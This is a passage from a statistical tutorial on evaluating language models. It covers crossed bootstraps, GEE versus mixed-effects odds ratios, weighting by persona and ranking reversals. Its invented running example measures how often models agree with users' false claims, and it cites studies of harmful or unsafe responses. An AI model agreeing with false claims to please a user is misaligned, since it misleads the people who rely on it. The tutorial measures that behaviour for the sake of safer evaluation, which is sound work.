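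*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* extends the method to any number of factors by using random weights instead of draws. Each item, persona and language model receives an independent weight with a mean of 1, and each response's weight is the product of those three weights. Weights of either 0 or 2 give the most stable variance estimates in large datasets. These weights are a poor choice for five language models, because there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five get a weight of 0 and no data remain.

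With few levels, the bootstrap can also no longer be relied on to overestimate uncertainty. With three factors, it counts the variation between repeats seven times and each two-way interaction three times. In the invented evaluation, this alone would raise the standard error from 0.047 to 0.050. But five language models resampled from the same five vary less, on average, than five drawn from a wider population, which lowers the estimate to about 0.046 on average. In any single evaluation, the estimate could be much too small, because the five language models might happen to be unusually alike. An interval taken directly from the spread of the bootstrap results also lacks the larger multiplier that a t distribution would provide.

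### How the bootstrap performs in language-model evaluations

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared naive intervals, a bootstrap of items, a bootstrap of whole clusters and hierarchical Bayesian regressions on question-answering benchmarks and a benchmark for AI agents. The methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates of performance, which could make differences between language models look significant when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

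Stability is a good reason to prefer a Bayesian regression when data are scarce, but a strong prior can hold a stable estimate near the wrong value.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested intervals for small evaluations by simulation and by drawing small samples from the results of large benchmarks. With fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case. For paired yes-or-no data, no bootstrap interval reached the intended coverage even with 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached the intended coverage for ratings and continuous scores but became too wide as samples grew. Arawjo recommends formula-based intervals, such as the Wilson interval for a single rate and the Bonett–Price interval for a difference between two paired rates. The simulations treated items as independent, so they do not directly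 test a crossed bootstrap. But a crossed evaluation with 40 items and 10 personas is well within the range where an ordinary bootstrap already performs badly.

### Two packages for evaluators

Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, chooses among these methods automatically. Its main function takes a spreadsheet with one row per score and returns intervals, pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple testing, and groups of statistically indistinguishable conditions. It accepts up to two crossed factors, such as language model and prompt, and compares every combination of their levels. It therefore treats those factors as fixed and only the items as a sample. The package detects repeats and provides intervals for them, but Arawjo has not yet published tests of those intervals.

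It can also use prediction-powered inference to correct for errors by a language model used as a grader. This method estimates the grader's bias from a random sample of human labels and removes it from the result. Arawjo found that the correction is still needed when the grader and humans agree closely. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of false positives was highest at values between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures of agreement, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The correction currently needs at least 50 items and a single factor, and it does not work with repeats, so the invented evaluation could not use it as designed.

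*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a smaller Python package for standard intervals, paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons and sample-size calculations. Chandrahas checked the main routines against established software or exact calculations. Its function for clustered data draws whole clusters with replacement, but along only one grouping. For the invented evaluation, it would give a standard error of about 0.024 with responses grouped by item, or 0.032 with responses grouped by language model, both well below 0.047.

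As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points) were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, though each would have been significant if tested alone. The analysis treated the models' scores as independent because the results for individual questions were not public. A paired test, which needs those results, might have found some of these gaps significant.

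## How do population-averaged and subject-specific estimates differ?

The instruction to correct errors had a coefficient of −1.0 in the mixed-effects regression, which holds the persona, item and language model constant, and about −0.8 in the GEE, which averages over them. Both estimates are correct. In other data, they can differ by a factor of two or more.

### Two definitions

Take one false claim and one language model, so that only the persona varies. A subject-specific estimate comes from a regression that includes the persona:

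logit P(agrees | persona) = β₀ + β₁ × instruction + b

Here b is the persona's random intercept, with variance τ². A population-averaged estimate comes from a regression for the average rate over personas:

logit P(agrees) = α₀ + α₁ × instruction

The subject-specific odds ratio, exp(β₁), compares the same persona with and without the instruction. The population-averaged odds ratio, exp(α₁), compares the average rate with the instruction to the average rate without it. Zeger, Liang and Albert set out the distinction under these names in 1988, for studies that measure the same people repeatedly. Sribney illustrates it with marriage and employment in *Comparing RE and PA models*. The subject-specific odds ratio compares a person's odds of having a job if married with the same person's odds if unmarried. The population-averaged odds ratio compares the odds for a married person picked at random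 with the odds for an unmarried person picked at random.

In a linear regression, the population-averaged and subject-specific coefficients are equal. If the rate itself were β₀ + β₁ × instruction + b, where b is the persona's random intercept, averaging over personas would replace b with its mean of zero and leave β₀ + β₁ × instruction. A random slope with mean zero would drop out too.

With a logit link, the average rate is:

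P(agrees) = average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × instruction + b)))

Setting b to zero in this formula gives a different answer because the relationship between logits and probabilities is curved. When agreement is rare, a persona well below the middle in logits can have an agreement rate only a few percentage points lower, because the rate can't go below 0%, while one equally far above the middle can have a rate dozens of points higher.

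### A case with very different personas

Suppose personas vary with a standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale, four times the value in the earlier invented results. The instruction lowers every persona's logit by 1, so the typical persona's logit falls from −3 to −4.

| Persona | Rate without instruction | Rate with instruction | Fall in points | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two standard deviations below the middle | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
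| One below | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Typical | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 | 0.37 |
| One above | 26.9% | 11.9% | 15.0 | 0.37 |
| Two above | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 | 0.37 |
| Average over all personas | 13.0% | 6.8% | 6.2 | 0.49 |

The average rate of 13.0% is nearly three times the typical persona's rate because a minority of personas get very high agreement. The instruction multiplies each persona's odds by 0.37, but the population-averaged odds ratio is 0.49.

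The population-averaged odds ratio is closer to 1 because different personas reach any given rate at different points, which makes the averaged curve flatter than each persona's curve. Raising one persona's rate from 10% to 90% requires its logit to rise by 4.4, while raising the average rate of these personas over the same range requires every logit to rise by about 6.8.

As with the clinical safety prompt, the comparison depends on the scale. The instruction's effect on the typical persona is stronger than its effect on the population when measured as an odds ratio, but less than half as large when measured in percentage points.

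The difference between the two estimates is unimportant when personas vary little. In Sribney's example, five people have intercepts ranging only from −0.2 to 0.2, and the odds ratio is 1.822 for each person and 1.817 for the population.

### The attenuation approximation

A textbook chapter, *Marginal versus Random-effects Models*, gives the usual approximation for a logistic regression with random intercepts:

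α₁ ≈ β₁ / √(1 + c²τ²), where c = 16√3/(15π), or about 0.588

With τ = 2, the divisor is √(1 + 0.346 × 4), or 1.54. This gives an approximate coefficient of −0.65 and odds ratio of 0.52, compared with the exact odds ratio of 0.49. Dividing the logits of −3 and −4 by 1.54 gives approximate average rates of 12.5% and 7.0%, compared with the exact rates of 13.0% and 6.8%.

The approximation treats the logit as a rescaled probit, a similar link based on the normal distribution. The probit version is exact. *A Geometric Perspective for Marginal R²* (Qin, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) gives the average rate under a probit link with random intercepts as Φ(η/√(1 + τ²)), where η is the sum of the fixed effects and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

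The approximation overstates the shrinkage here because most rates are low. At low rates, the logit is almost equal to the logarithm of the rate. With a log link, random intercepts multiply every average rate by the same factor, exp(τ²/2), which cancels in the ratio between two conditions. For a behaviour that is rare under nearly every persona, the population-averaged and subject-specific odds ratios will therefore be closer than the approximation predicts.

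### Non-collapsibility and confounding

Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because its value for a population need not be an average of its values in the groups within it. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example with two groups of equal size. Treatment raises the rate of an outcome from 50% to 83.3% in one group and from 90.9% to 98.0% in the other. The odds ratio is 5 in each group. Across the two groups combined, the rate rises from 70.5% to 90.7%, and the odds ratio is 4.1.

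When the groups share an odds ratio, the population-averaged odds ratio is always closer to 1, by an amount that depends on how the population is divided among the groups. In an example from *Rothman diagrams: the geometry of causal inference in epidemiology* (2023), the odds ratio is 1.537 in each of two age groups but 1.229 in the whole population, which is split almost evenly between them. *Rothman diagrams: the geometry of association measure modification and collapsibility* (2025) adds that the difference will be small unless the grouping factor strongly affects the outcome and the odds ratio within groups is far from 1.

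Confounding is a different problem, which arises when the two conditions contain different mixtures of personas. Suppose the instruction lowers agreement from 50% to 26.9% for one of two personas and from 10% to 3.9% for the other, so both odds ratios are 0.37.

| Responses from the first persona | Rate without instruction | Rate with instruction | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half in each condition | 30.0% | 15.4% | 0.43 |
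| 10% without the instruction, 90% with it | 14.0% | 24.6% | 2.0 |

The 0.43 is correct for a population split equally between the two personas, but the 2.0 is wrong for any population because it makes a helpful instruction look harmful. Crossing personas with conditions prevents this confounding but does not affect non-collapsibility. The confounding can return if refusals remove many more responses from one condition than from the other.

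In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) give weights for combining the effects within groups into the effect for the whole population, when effects are measured as differences or ratios of rates. In the table of personas, for example, the population's fall of 6.2 points is the average of the personas' falls. The paper also shows that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

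A common check for confounding is to add a variable to the regression and see whether the estimate changes. This check can mislead in logistic regression, because adding a variable can change the quantity being estimated even when there is no confounding. For example, an evaluator who adds persona to a logistic regression on perfectly balanced data may see the odds ratio move from 0.49 to 0.37 and wrongly conclude that personas had biased the first estimate.

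### The toenail trial

Biostatisticians often illustrate the difference with a trial of two drugs for a fungal toenail infection. *Longitudinal and incomplete clinical studies* (Verbeke and Molenberghs, 2005) analysed 294 of the trial's patients, all with an infected big toenail. Doctors examined each patient up to seven times over 12 months and recorded whether the infection was severe. The share of severe infections fell from 37.0% to 10.5% with treatment A and from 37.2% to 4.6% with treatment B.

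Verbeke and Molenberghs fitted a GEE, and a GLMM with a random intercept for each patient. In both models, each treatment had its own starting level and monthly change in the logit. The ratios come from the textbook chapter, which uses the same results.

| Coefficient | GLMM (standard error) | GEE (standard error) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting logit, A | −1.63 (0.44) | −0.72 (0.17) | 2.26 |
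| Starting logit, B | −1.75 (0.45) | −0.65 (0.17) | 2.69 |
| Monthly change, A | −0.40 (0.05) | −0.14 (0.03) | 2.87 |
| Monthly change, B | −0.57 (0.06) | −0.25 (0.04) | 2.22 |

For an individual patient on treatment A, the odds of severe infection fall by a third each month, while the odds for the whole group fall by only 13%. The two estimates differ this much because the patients' intercepts vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4.02. The approximation puts the ratio of subject-specific to population-averaged coefficients at 2.56, in the middle of the observed ratios.

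The GLMM gives larger coefficients but also larger standard errors, so its estimates are not stronger evidence. The difference between the two treatments' monthly changes has a p-value of 0.026 in the GLMM and 0.016 in the GEE. Verbeke and Molenberghs warn against calling the gap between the two sets of coefficients a bias, because they estimate different quantities.

The published coefficients imply these rates for treatment A:

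| | Start | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 37.0% | 10.5% |
| GEE | 32.7% | 8.3% |
| GLMM, averaged over patients | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| GLMM, patient with a random intercept of zero | 16.4% | 0.2% |

The averaged GLMM roughly agrees with the GEE. They need not match exactly, partly because 24% of the patients left early and the two methods make different assumptions about missing data. The last row is far from the observed rates because it describes a patient in the middle of the distribution. Reading that row as the share of patients still severely infected after a year would be wrong by a factor of about 50.

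GLMM estimates also depend on the software's fitting method. The textbook chapter compares an accurate numerical method with two faster approximations. The accurate method estimated the variance between patients at 16.0, while the approximations estimated it at 4.7 and 2.5. Their estimates of monthly change were also closer to the GEE's, so a poorly fitted GLMM can produce an estimate between the population-averaged and subject-specific ones.

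Questions in a behavioural evaluation can differ as much as the toenail patients did. In Ping and colleagues' study of false medical claims, the standard deviation between questions was 4.21. Their odds ratios hold the question constant, and the corresponding population-averaged ratios would be considerably closer to 1.

### The dispute among biostatisticians

Zeger, Liang and Albert treated population-averaged and subject-specific approaches as tools for different questions. Lindsey and Lambert (1998), in *On the appropriateness of marginal models for repeated measurements in clinical trials*, thought the population-averaged approach was used too widely. They objected that its curves may not describe any possible individual, and that it can show a treatment to be better on average when it is worse for every patient. They accepted such regressions for descriptive work such as sample surveys,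 but urged great care when using them in experiments.

Their first objection applies to the invented personas. A persona whose rate is 13.0% without the instruction would fall to 5.2% with it, so no persona's rate falls from 13.0% to 6.8%, as the population average does. The second objection cannot affect average rates in a balanced crossed evaluation, because both conditions contain the same personas. If the rate falls for each persona, the average must fall too.

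Lee and Nelder (2004) considered the subject-specific regression fundamental because an analyst can derive population averages from it. They thought that comparing its coefficients directly with those of a GEE failed to compare like with like. In the toenail data, averaging the GLMM did bring its rates close to those of the GEE. But the accuracy of the derived averages depends on the assumptions about the random effects, and the same GLMM also needed an accurate fitting method before its variance could be trusted.

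Heagerty and Zeger (2000), in *Marginalized Multilevel Models and Likelihood Inference*, show that subject-specific coefficients are more sensitive than population-averaged ones to assumptions about the distribution of the random effects. In one of their examples, rats were exposed to a toxic substance, and the variation between litters differed between treated and untreated animals. Allowing for this difference greatly changed the subject-specific treatment effect.

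The same thing could happen with personas. Suppose the instruction leaves the typical persona's logit at −3 but halves the standard deviation between personas from 2 to 1. The average rate falls from 13.0% to 6.9%, almost the same as before. The population's odds ratio is about 0.5 in both cases, but the typical persona's is 0.37 in the earlier case and 1 in this one. Here the instruction reduces agreement with the personas that had the highest agreement rates and slightly raises it with those that had the lowest. A regression with only random intercepts would estimate a fall in the odds for every persona. Adding a random slope for the instruction, correlated with the intercept, could distinguish the two cases.

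Heagerty and Zeger's solution is to separate the choice of coefficient from the choice of random effects. The analyst writes the regression for the average rate, as in a GEE, and adds a second equation for the individual persona:

logit P(agrees | persona) = Δ + b

The software solves for the Δ that makes the persona-level rates average to the rate in the first equation. With a standard deviation of 2 and average rates of 13.0% and 6.8%, Δ is −3 and −4, respectively. The coefficients then describe the population, while the full probability model still allows likelihood-based tests and describes how much personas differ. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) and *A Transformation Perspective on Marginal and Conditional Models* (2019) present other ways to do this, and the second avoids numerical integration.

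The biostatistician Thomas Lumley makes a different complaint in his slides *Will the real subject-specific odds ratio please stand up?* In his example, researchers estimate an anti-smoking programme's odds ratio for smoking in the past week. They assess each person three times, so they add a random effect for the person, which moves the odds ratio further from 1. They then learn that the programme used discussion groups, and later that doctors ran the groups. Adding a random effect for the group moves the odds ratio again, as does adding one for the doctor. Each new odds ratio makes the previous one look like a diluted estimate of the true effect, while the population-averaged odds ratio stays the same.

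This is a good reason to list what the regression holds constant whenever reporting a subject-specific odds ratio. Population-averaged odds ratios have a similar weakness because they depend on the population. If the personas had a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions, the same effect on every persona would give a population odds ratio of 0.39 instead of 0.49. Two evaluators could therefore report different effects for an instruction that worked identically in both evaluations, because one chose more varied personas than the other.

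### What crossing adds

The subject in a crossed evaluation can be a persona, an item, a language model or any combination of them, whereas in the toenail trial it is always a patient. The evaluator can average over some of these and hold the others constant. The table uses the earlier invented regression, which has an intercept of −2.0, an instruction effect of −1.0 and random-effect variances that add up to 2.60. Each factor held constant is set to its typical value, a random effect of zero.

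| Averaged over | Held constant | Variance averaged over | Rate without instruction | Rate with instruction | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Item, persona, language model | 0 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0.37 |
| Personas | Item, language model | 0.45 | 13.7% | 5.7% | 0.38 |
| Items | Persona, language model | 1.90 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.44 |
| Items and personas | Language model | 2.25 | 19.0% | 9.7% | 0.46 |
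| Items, personas and language models | Nothing | 2.60 | 19.8% | 10.4% | 0.47 |

Averaging over a factor also averages over its interactions. For example, the variance of 0.45 for personas is 0.25 for the personas themselves plus 0.10 for each of their two interactions. Most of the increase from 0.37 to 0.47 comes from items, because false claims differ much more than personas do in these results. The labels "population-averaged" and "subject-specific" are therefore incomplete unless the evaluator says which factors were averaged over.

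Published evaluations differ in what their estimates average over and what they hold constant. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) fits a GEE to 87,552 pass-or-fail results on 304 database queries. It includes the language model and the persona as predictors, so its coefficients hold both constant and average over the differences between queries that its other predictors don't explain. *Not What, But How* (2026) compares three language models' responses to the same online posts with a GEE that averages over posts. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to distressed and delusional users, uses logistic and ordinal mixed-effects regressions with random intercepts for persona and conversation, so its coefficients describe a given persona in a given conversation.

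An evaluator can also fit both kinds of model. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) fitted both to 214 judgments of which learner a teaching video was meant for, with crossed random intercepts for video and rater in the GLMM. The two regressions agreed on every comparison between groups of videos. Such agreement gives some reassurance about whether an effect exists, but the coefficients still aren't interchangeable.

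### Averaging a fitted GLMM

In a balanced crossed evaluation, the raw rates are averages over the tested items, personas and language models, so they require no regression. Averaging the predictions of a fitted GLMM is useful when responses are missing, or when the evaluator wants one language model's rate over a wider population of items and personas.

The average rate is an integral over the distribution of the random effects:

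average rate = ∫ [1 / (1 + exp(−(η + v)))] × φ(v; 0, σ²) dv

Here η is the sum of everything held constant, σ² is the total variance of the random effects being averaged over, and φ is the normal density. Qin and colleagues list the links that have an exact formula. The logit has none, so software usually applies Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a weighted average of the rate at a few chosen points. For the personas with a standard deviation of 2, a five-point version averages the rates for the typical persona (weight 0.533), personas 1.36 standard deviations either side (0.222 each) and personas 2.86 either side (0.011 each). It gives 13.2% without the instruction and 6.7% with it, close to the exact 13.0% and 6.8%.

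Simulation is easier to adapt. The evaluator draws a large number of random effects from the fitted distribution, converts each resulting logit to a rate and takes the mean. Language model A's random effect in the earlier example was +0.9. To average over items and personas while holding A constant, the evaluator keeps that 0.9 and draws the other terms, whose variances add up to 2.25. In R:

```
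v <- rnorm(1e6, mean = 0, sd = sqrt(2.25))
mean(plogis(-2.0 + 0.9 + v))         # without the instruction: 0.31
mean(plogis(-2.0 + 0.9 - 1.0 + v))   # with the instruction: 0.18
```

If the regression has random slopes, the evaluator draws each slope together with its intercept, using their estimated correlation, and adds the slope to the logit only when the instruction is present. A million draws make the simulation error negligible but do not reduce the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients and variances. To compute an interval that reflects this uncertainty, the evaluator repeats the calculation with many plausible sets of estimates, such as draws from a Bayesian posterior.

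The result is a set of average rates, not a new logistic regression. This hardly matters with two conditions, because any two rates define an odds ratio. But for a predictor such as conversation length, the averaged curve is generally no longer logistic, so no single coefficient describes it exactly. The textbook chapter recommends plotting the curve.

### A study that chose GEE for its averages

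In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write short case histories of invented patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. The models received a diagram of how the patient's symptoms sustain one another in the full condition, and only demographic details in the simplest condition. One hundred clinicians then gave 1,600 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a case history. They attributed 14.7% of the full versions and about 78% of the simplest ones to AI.

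Oren and colleagues chose a GEE clustered on clinicians over a mixed-effects logistic regression to analyse these judgments, because they wanted to know how a randomly selected clinician would respond, not how much a particular clinician's odds would change. The odds ratio was 0.050, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.068.

The researchers expected the choice between population-averaged and subject-specific estimates to make little difference, because clinicians accounted for only about 8% of the residual variance. The attenuation formula supports this expectation. If that 8% applies on the logit scale, the odds ratio for a given clinician would be about 0.043.

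But the regression also averages over the language models that wrote the case histories, and those differed much more. Clinicians attributed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's full versions to AI, compared with 31% of Qwen2.5-32B's. Odds ratios calculated from the published rates for each of the eleven language models range from 0 to about 0.045, all below the overall odds ratio of 0.050. Non-collapsibility would produce this pattern, and confounding is an unlikely explanation because the evaluation used the same language models in both conditions, in roughly equal numbers.

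The rate at which clinicians suspected AI fell roughly fivefold, from 78% to 14.7%, but an odds ratio of 0.050 is easy to misread as a twentyfold fall. The two percentages are a more direct answer to Oren and colleagues' question about a randomly selected clinician than either kind of odds ratio.

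## Which safety questions does each estimate answer?

Whether to use a population-averaged or a subject-specific estimate depends on the decision the estimate will inform. The table matches five common safety questions with the quantity needed to answer each.

| Question | Estimand |
| --- | --- |
| How many bad responses will deployment produce? | The average rate over the expected conversations, multiplied by their number |
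| Does a safeguard help a given kind of user? | The change in that persona's rate, averaged over items |
| Do some users face much higher risk? | The distribution of rates across personas |
| Which of two language models is safer? | The difference between their average rates for a stated mix of users |
| Will a finding hold for the next language model? | The range of likely effects in a single new language model |

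Counting bad responses and ranking language models require population-averaged estimates, and the question about a given kind of user requires a subject-specific estimate. The other two questions are about how much rates or effects vary, so no average can answer them.

### Counting bad responses

Suppose a company deploys language model A, which agreed with 20% of the false claims in the evaluation. The standard error, allowing for new claims and personas, is 3.8 percentage points. If users make 100,000 false claims a month, the company should expect the model to agree with about 20,000 of them, with an interval from about 12,500 to 27,500. Chance variation between individual responses would change the total by only a few hundred. Most of the uncertainty comes from having tested only 40 claims and ten personas.

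The rate for a typical persona would be the wrong one to use for predicting the number of bad responses. In the earlier example with very different personas, that rate was 4.7%, while the average was 13.0%, so using it would give a prediction of 4,700 bad responses per 100,000 conversations instead of 13,000.

Broadwater (2026) makes this kind of calculation in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, using 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. In a benchmark-style run with three responses per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, a grading model marked 19.5% of Gemma's responses and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's as failures. At those rates, 100,000 such prompts would produce about 19,500 failures from Gemma and 7,800 from GPT-OSS.

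Broadwater concludes that testing with few repeats can hide large differences in reliability. More repeats make a failure rate more precise and reveal prompts that fail only occasionally. But they cannot alone explain the contrast between these runs, because an average over three responses per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100. Under the paper's scoring rules, the labels from the longer run give scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The benchmark-style scores are so different that the grading or some other setting probably differed between the runs.

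The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Responses counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful, or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, no clear refusal, or incoherent | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater's projection also holds only if the 100,000 prompts are like the ones tested. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained such a prompt, 100,000 conversations would produce about 20 failures from Gemma and 8 from GPT-OSS. Correlated failures would make the actual total harder to predict but would not change the expected total, so the projection does not need the independence assumption that Broadwater states.

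### Whose average?

Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, discuss trials that assign whole groups (clusters), such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment. In their hypothetical example, the treatment effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 participants and 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if every participant counts equally and 3 if every cluster does. Both averages are correct. For a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, the participant average is more useful because it describes the effect on the whole patient population. For a programme meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest.

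In a deployed chatbot, users correspond to the clusters and their conversations to the participants. The average over conversations will differ from the average over users if heavy users have different rates from light users. Kahan and colleagues call this kind of link between usage and rate "informative cluster size".

A balanced crossed evaluation gives every persona the same number of responses, so its raw rate is an equally weighted average over personas. An average over conversations requires usage data from outside the evaluation. The test material may also not represent the intended users. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) audited 16 evaluation resources and found gaps between their documented data sources and the people they were meant to represent.

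Analysts of real conversation logs must also account for some users having many more conversations than others. A mixed-effects regression, or a GEE with an exchangeable working correlation, gives large clusters more weight than small ones, but not in proportion to their size. In the invented trial, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, such an analysis would estimate an effect of about 2.5, which is neither the participant average nor the cluster average, and more data would not correct it. A GEE with an independent working correlation estimates the participant average, or the cluster average if the analyst weights each response by the inverse of its cluster's size.

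Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, show that the choice of weights is separate from the choice between population-averaged and subject-specific effects, which gives four estimands. Suppose the instruction to correct errors lowers agreement from 10% to 4% for a persona with 90% of conversations, and from 50% to 40% for a persona with the other 10%. We can measure the effect as the ratio of agreement with the instruction to agreement without it. The population-averaged ratio, which averages agreement across personas before dividing, is 0.54 if conversations are weighted equally and 0.73 if personas are. The subject-specific ratio, which divides within each persona before averaging, is 0.44 if conversations are weighted equally and 0.60 if personas are.

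| Weights | Fall in percentage points | Population-averaged odds ratio | Subject-specific odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By share of conversations | 6.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Equal for the two personas | 8.0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

(The subject-specific column averages the logarithms of the two personas' odds ratios and converts the result back.)

In the paper's reanalysis of a real trial, one estimand gave an odds ratio of 1.38 (p = 0.17) and another gave 1.83 (p = 0.03), so only the second was statistically significant. If the analyst reports differences in percentage points instead, only the weights are left to choose, because subtracting before or after averaging gives the same result. A difference in percentage points is also defined for a persona that never produces a bad response, whereas a subject-specific odds ratio is not.

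### A ranking that reverses

Persona weights can also change which language model looks safer. For example, language model A might give bad responses 1% of the time to a common persona and 20% of the time to a rare one, while B does so 2.5% of the time to both.

| Rare persona's share of conversations | Average rate for A | Average rate for B | Safer on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (equal weights) | 10.5% | 2.5% | B |
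| 7.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% | Neither |
| 2% | 1.4% | 2.5% | A |

A crossed evaluation would report the 50% row by default, even if the rare persona accounted for only 2% of real use. Averaging over users rather than conversations can also change the ranking. If people like the rare persona are 2% of users but each has five times as many conversations as others, they account for 9.3% of conversations. A is then safer averaged over users (1.4% against 2.5%), but B is safer averaged over conversations (2.5% against 2.8%).

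Developers may not know what weights to use, because they may not know who will use a language model and the mix of users may change after release. Evaluators can still publish the rate for each persona, so that others can apply their own weights, and report the rare persona's share of use at which the ranking reverses. In this example, a company that expects that share to be between 1% and 3% knows that A has the lower average. If the share could be between 2% and 15%, the company cannot rank the two by their averages.

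*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) extends this idea to any number of groups. Its "sign-flip radius" is the smallest change in weights that removes one system's lead, counting both the weight taken from some groups and the weight added to others. If the rare persona starts with a 2% share of use, the radius is 0.118, because 5.9 percentage points must move from the common persona to the rare one. If the two personas start with equal weights, the radius is 0.84. Reweighting cannot fix a comparison in which one of the systems has no results for a group in the target population, and Huang classifies such comparisons as unsupported.

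Imprecision may prevent a ranking more often than the choice of weights does. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. Five pairs had a clear winner, the winner of one pair depended on the weights, and the other 39 were too close or too uncertain to call. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

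Even with the right weights, an average can hide harm to a small group. If the rare persona accounts for 2% of 100,000 conversations, A produces about 1,380 bad responses and B about 2,500, but people like the rare persona receive 400 of A's and 50 of B's. Choosing A for its better average therefore gives this group eight times as many bad responses, while choosing B to protect the worst-off persona adds 1,120 bad responses overall. Statistics cannot settle that choice, so evaluators should report both the average and the rate for the worst-off persona. A developer could also set a maximum rate for any persona, such as 5%, before comparing averages.

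### The effect on one kind of user

A company that wants to protect nervous first-year students needs to know how much the rate changes for that persona on the language model it uses. Effects this specific are hard to measure in medicine. If a drug lowers the share of people with headaches from 20% to 10%, it may have halved everyone's risk, or it may have eliminated the risk for some people and done nothing for the rest. Senn (2017), in *Response quality and variation*, points out that nobody can treat the same headache twice, so one of the two outcomes is always unobserved. *Mastering variation* (2016) concludes that the common belief that response to treatment has a strong personal element lacks sound statistical evidence.

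Doctors can get closer with an n-of-1 trial, which switches one patient repeatedly between treatments in a random order. According to *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016), a set of these trials can separate differences in how patients respond to treatment from other variation. But the condition generally has to be long-term and the treatment's effects have to be reversible, and an earlier treatment may still be affecting the patient when the next one begins.

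An evaluator of language models can avoid these difficulties by running the same persona and item many times in both conditions, with a fresh conversation each time. In the earlier regression example, the instruction lowered the probability that language model A would agree with the retired chemistry teacher about Sydney from 57% to 33%. A direct measurement of that difference would have a standard error of 30 percentage points with five repeats per condition, 7 points with 100, and 2 points with 1,000. This comparison requires no assumption about how effects vary across personas or items. The evaluator can measure both probabilities as precisely as the budget allows, but still cannot know what would have happened in a particular conversation under the other condition.

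Critics object that subject-specific estimates are noisy, which is true of the invented evaluation with five repeats. Averaged over the 40 items, noise between repeats gives each persona's estimated effect for language model A a standard error of 3.4 points. The true effects vary between personas by only about 3.2 points, so chance would strongly affect a ranking of the personas. Fifty repeats would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. Partial pooling, which Araujo and colleagues also describe for patients, helps when repeats are limited.

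If the conclusion is about false claims in general, the choice of these 40 claims adds an error of about 1 point to the estimated effect, and running more repeats on the same claims does not reduce that error.

### Users at much higher risk

To tell whether some users face much higher risk, an evaluator needs the distribution of rates across personas. In the earlier example with very different personas, the average rate of agreement with false claims was 13.0%, but one persona in ten had a rate above 39%. That tenth received nearly half of all the agreeing responses. An evaluator could report these figures, or the share of personas whose rate exceeds a chosen limit, alongside the average.

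The observed rates vary more than the true rates because they include noise. For language model A in the invented evaluation, the observed spread is about 5% too large with five repeats and 22% too large with one. Partially pooled estimates vary too little. The evaluator should therefore use the persona variance from the regression to describe the spread.

A small sample can also miss a high-risk group. Ten randomly chosen personas have a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of users. An evaluator would need 59 personas for a 95% chance of including at least one member of that group. If the evaluator already suspects that a group is at high risk, it is better to include it deliberately and give it the correct weight in any average.

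Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, found that the same response can be safe for one user and unsafe for another. They collected advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A grading model scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a profile of a user with low, medium or high vulnerability. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote the profiles. For highly vulnerable users, the score dropped from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) once the grader saw the profile. For users with low vulnerability, answers scored 5 to 6 with the profile, so the score without it was, if anything, slightly too low.

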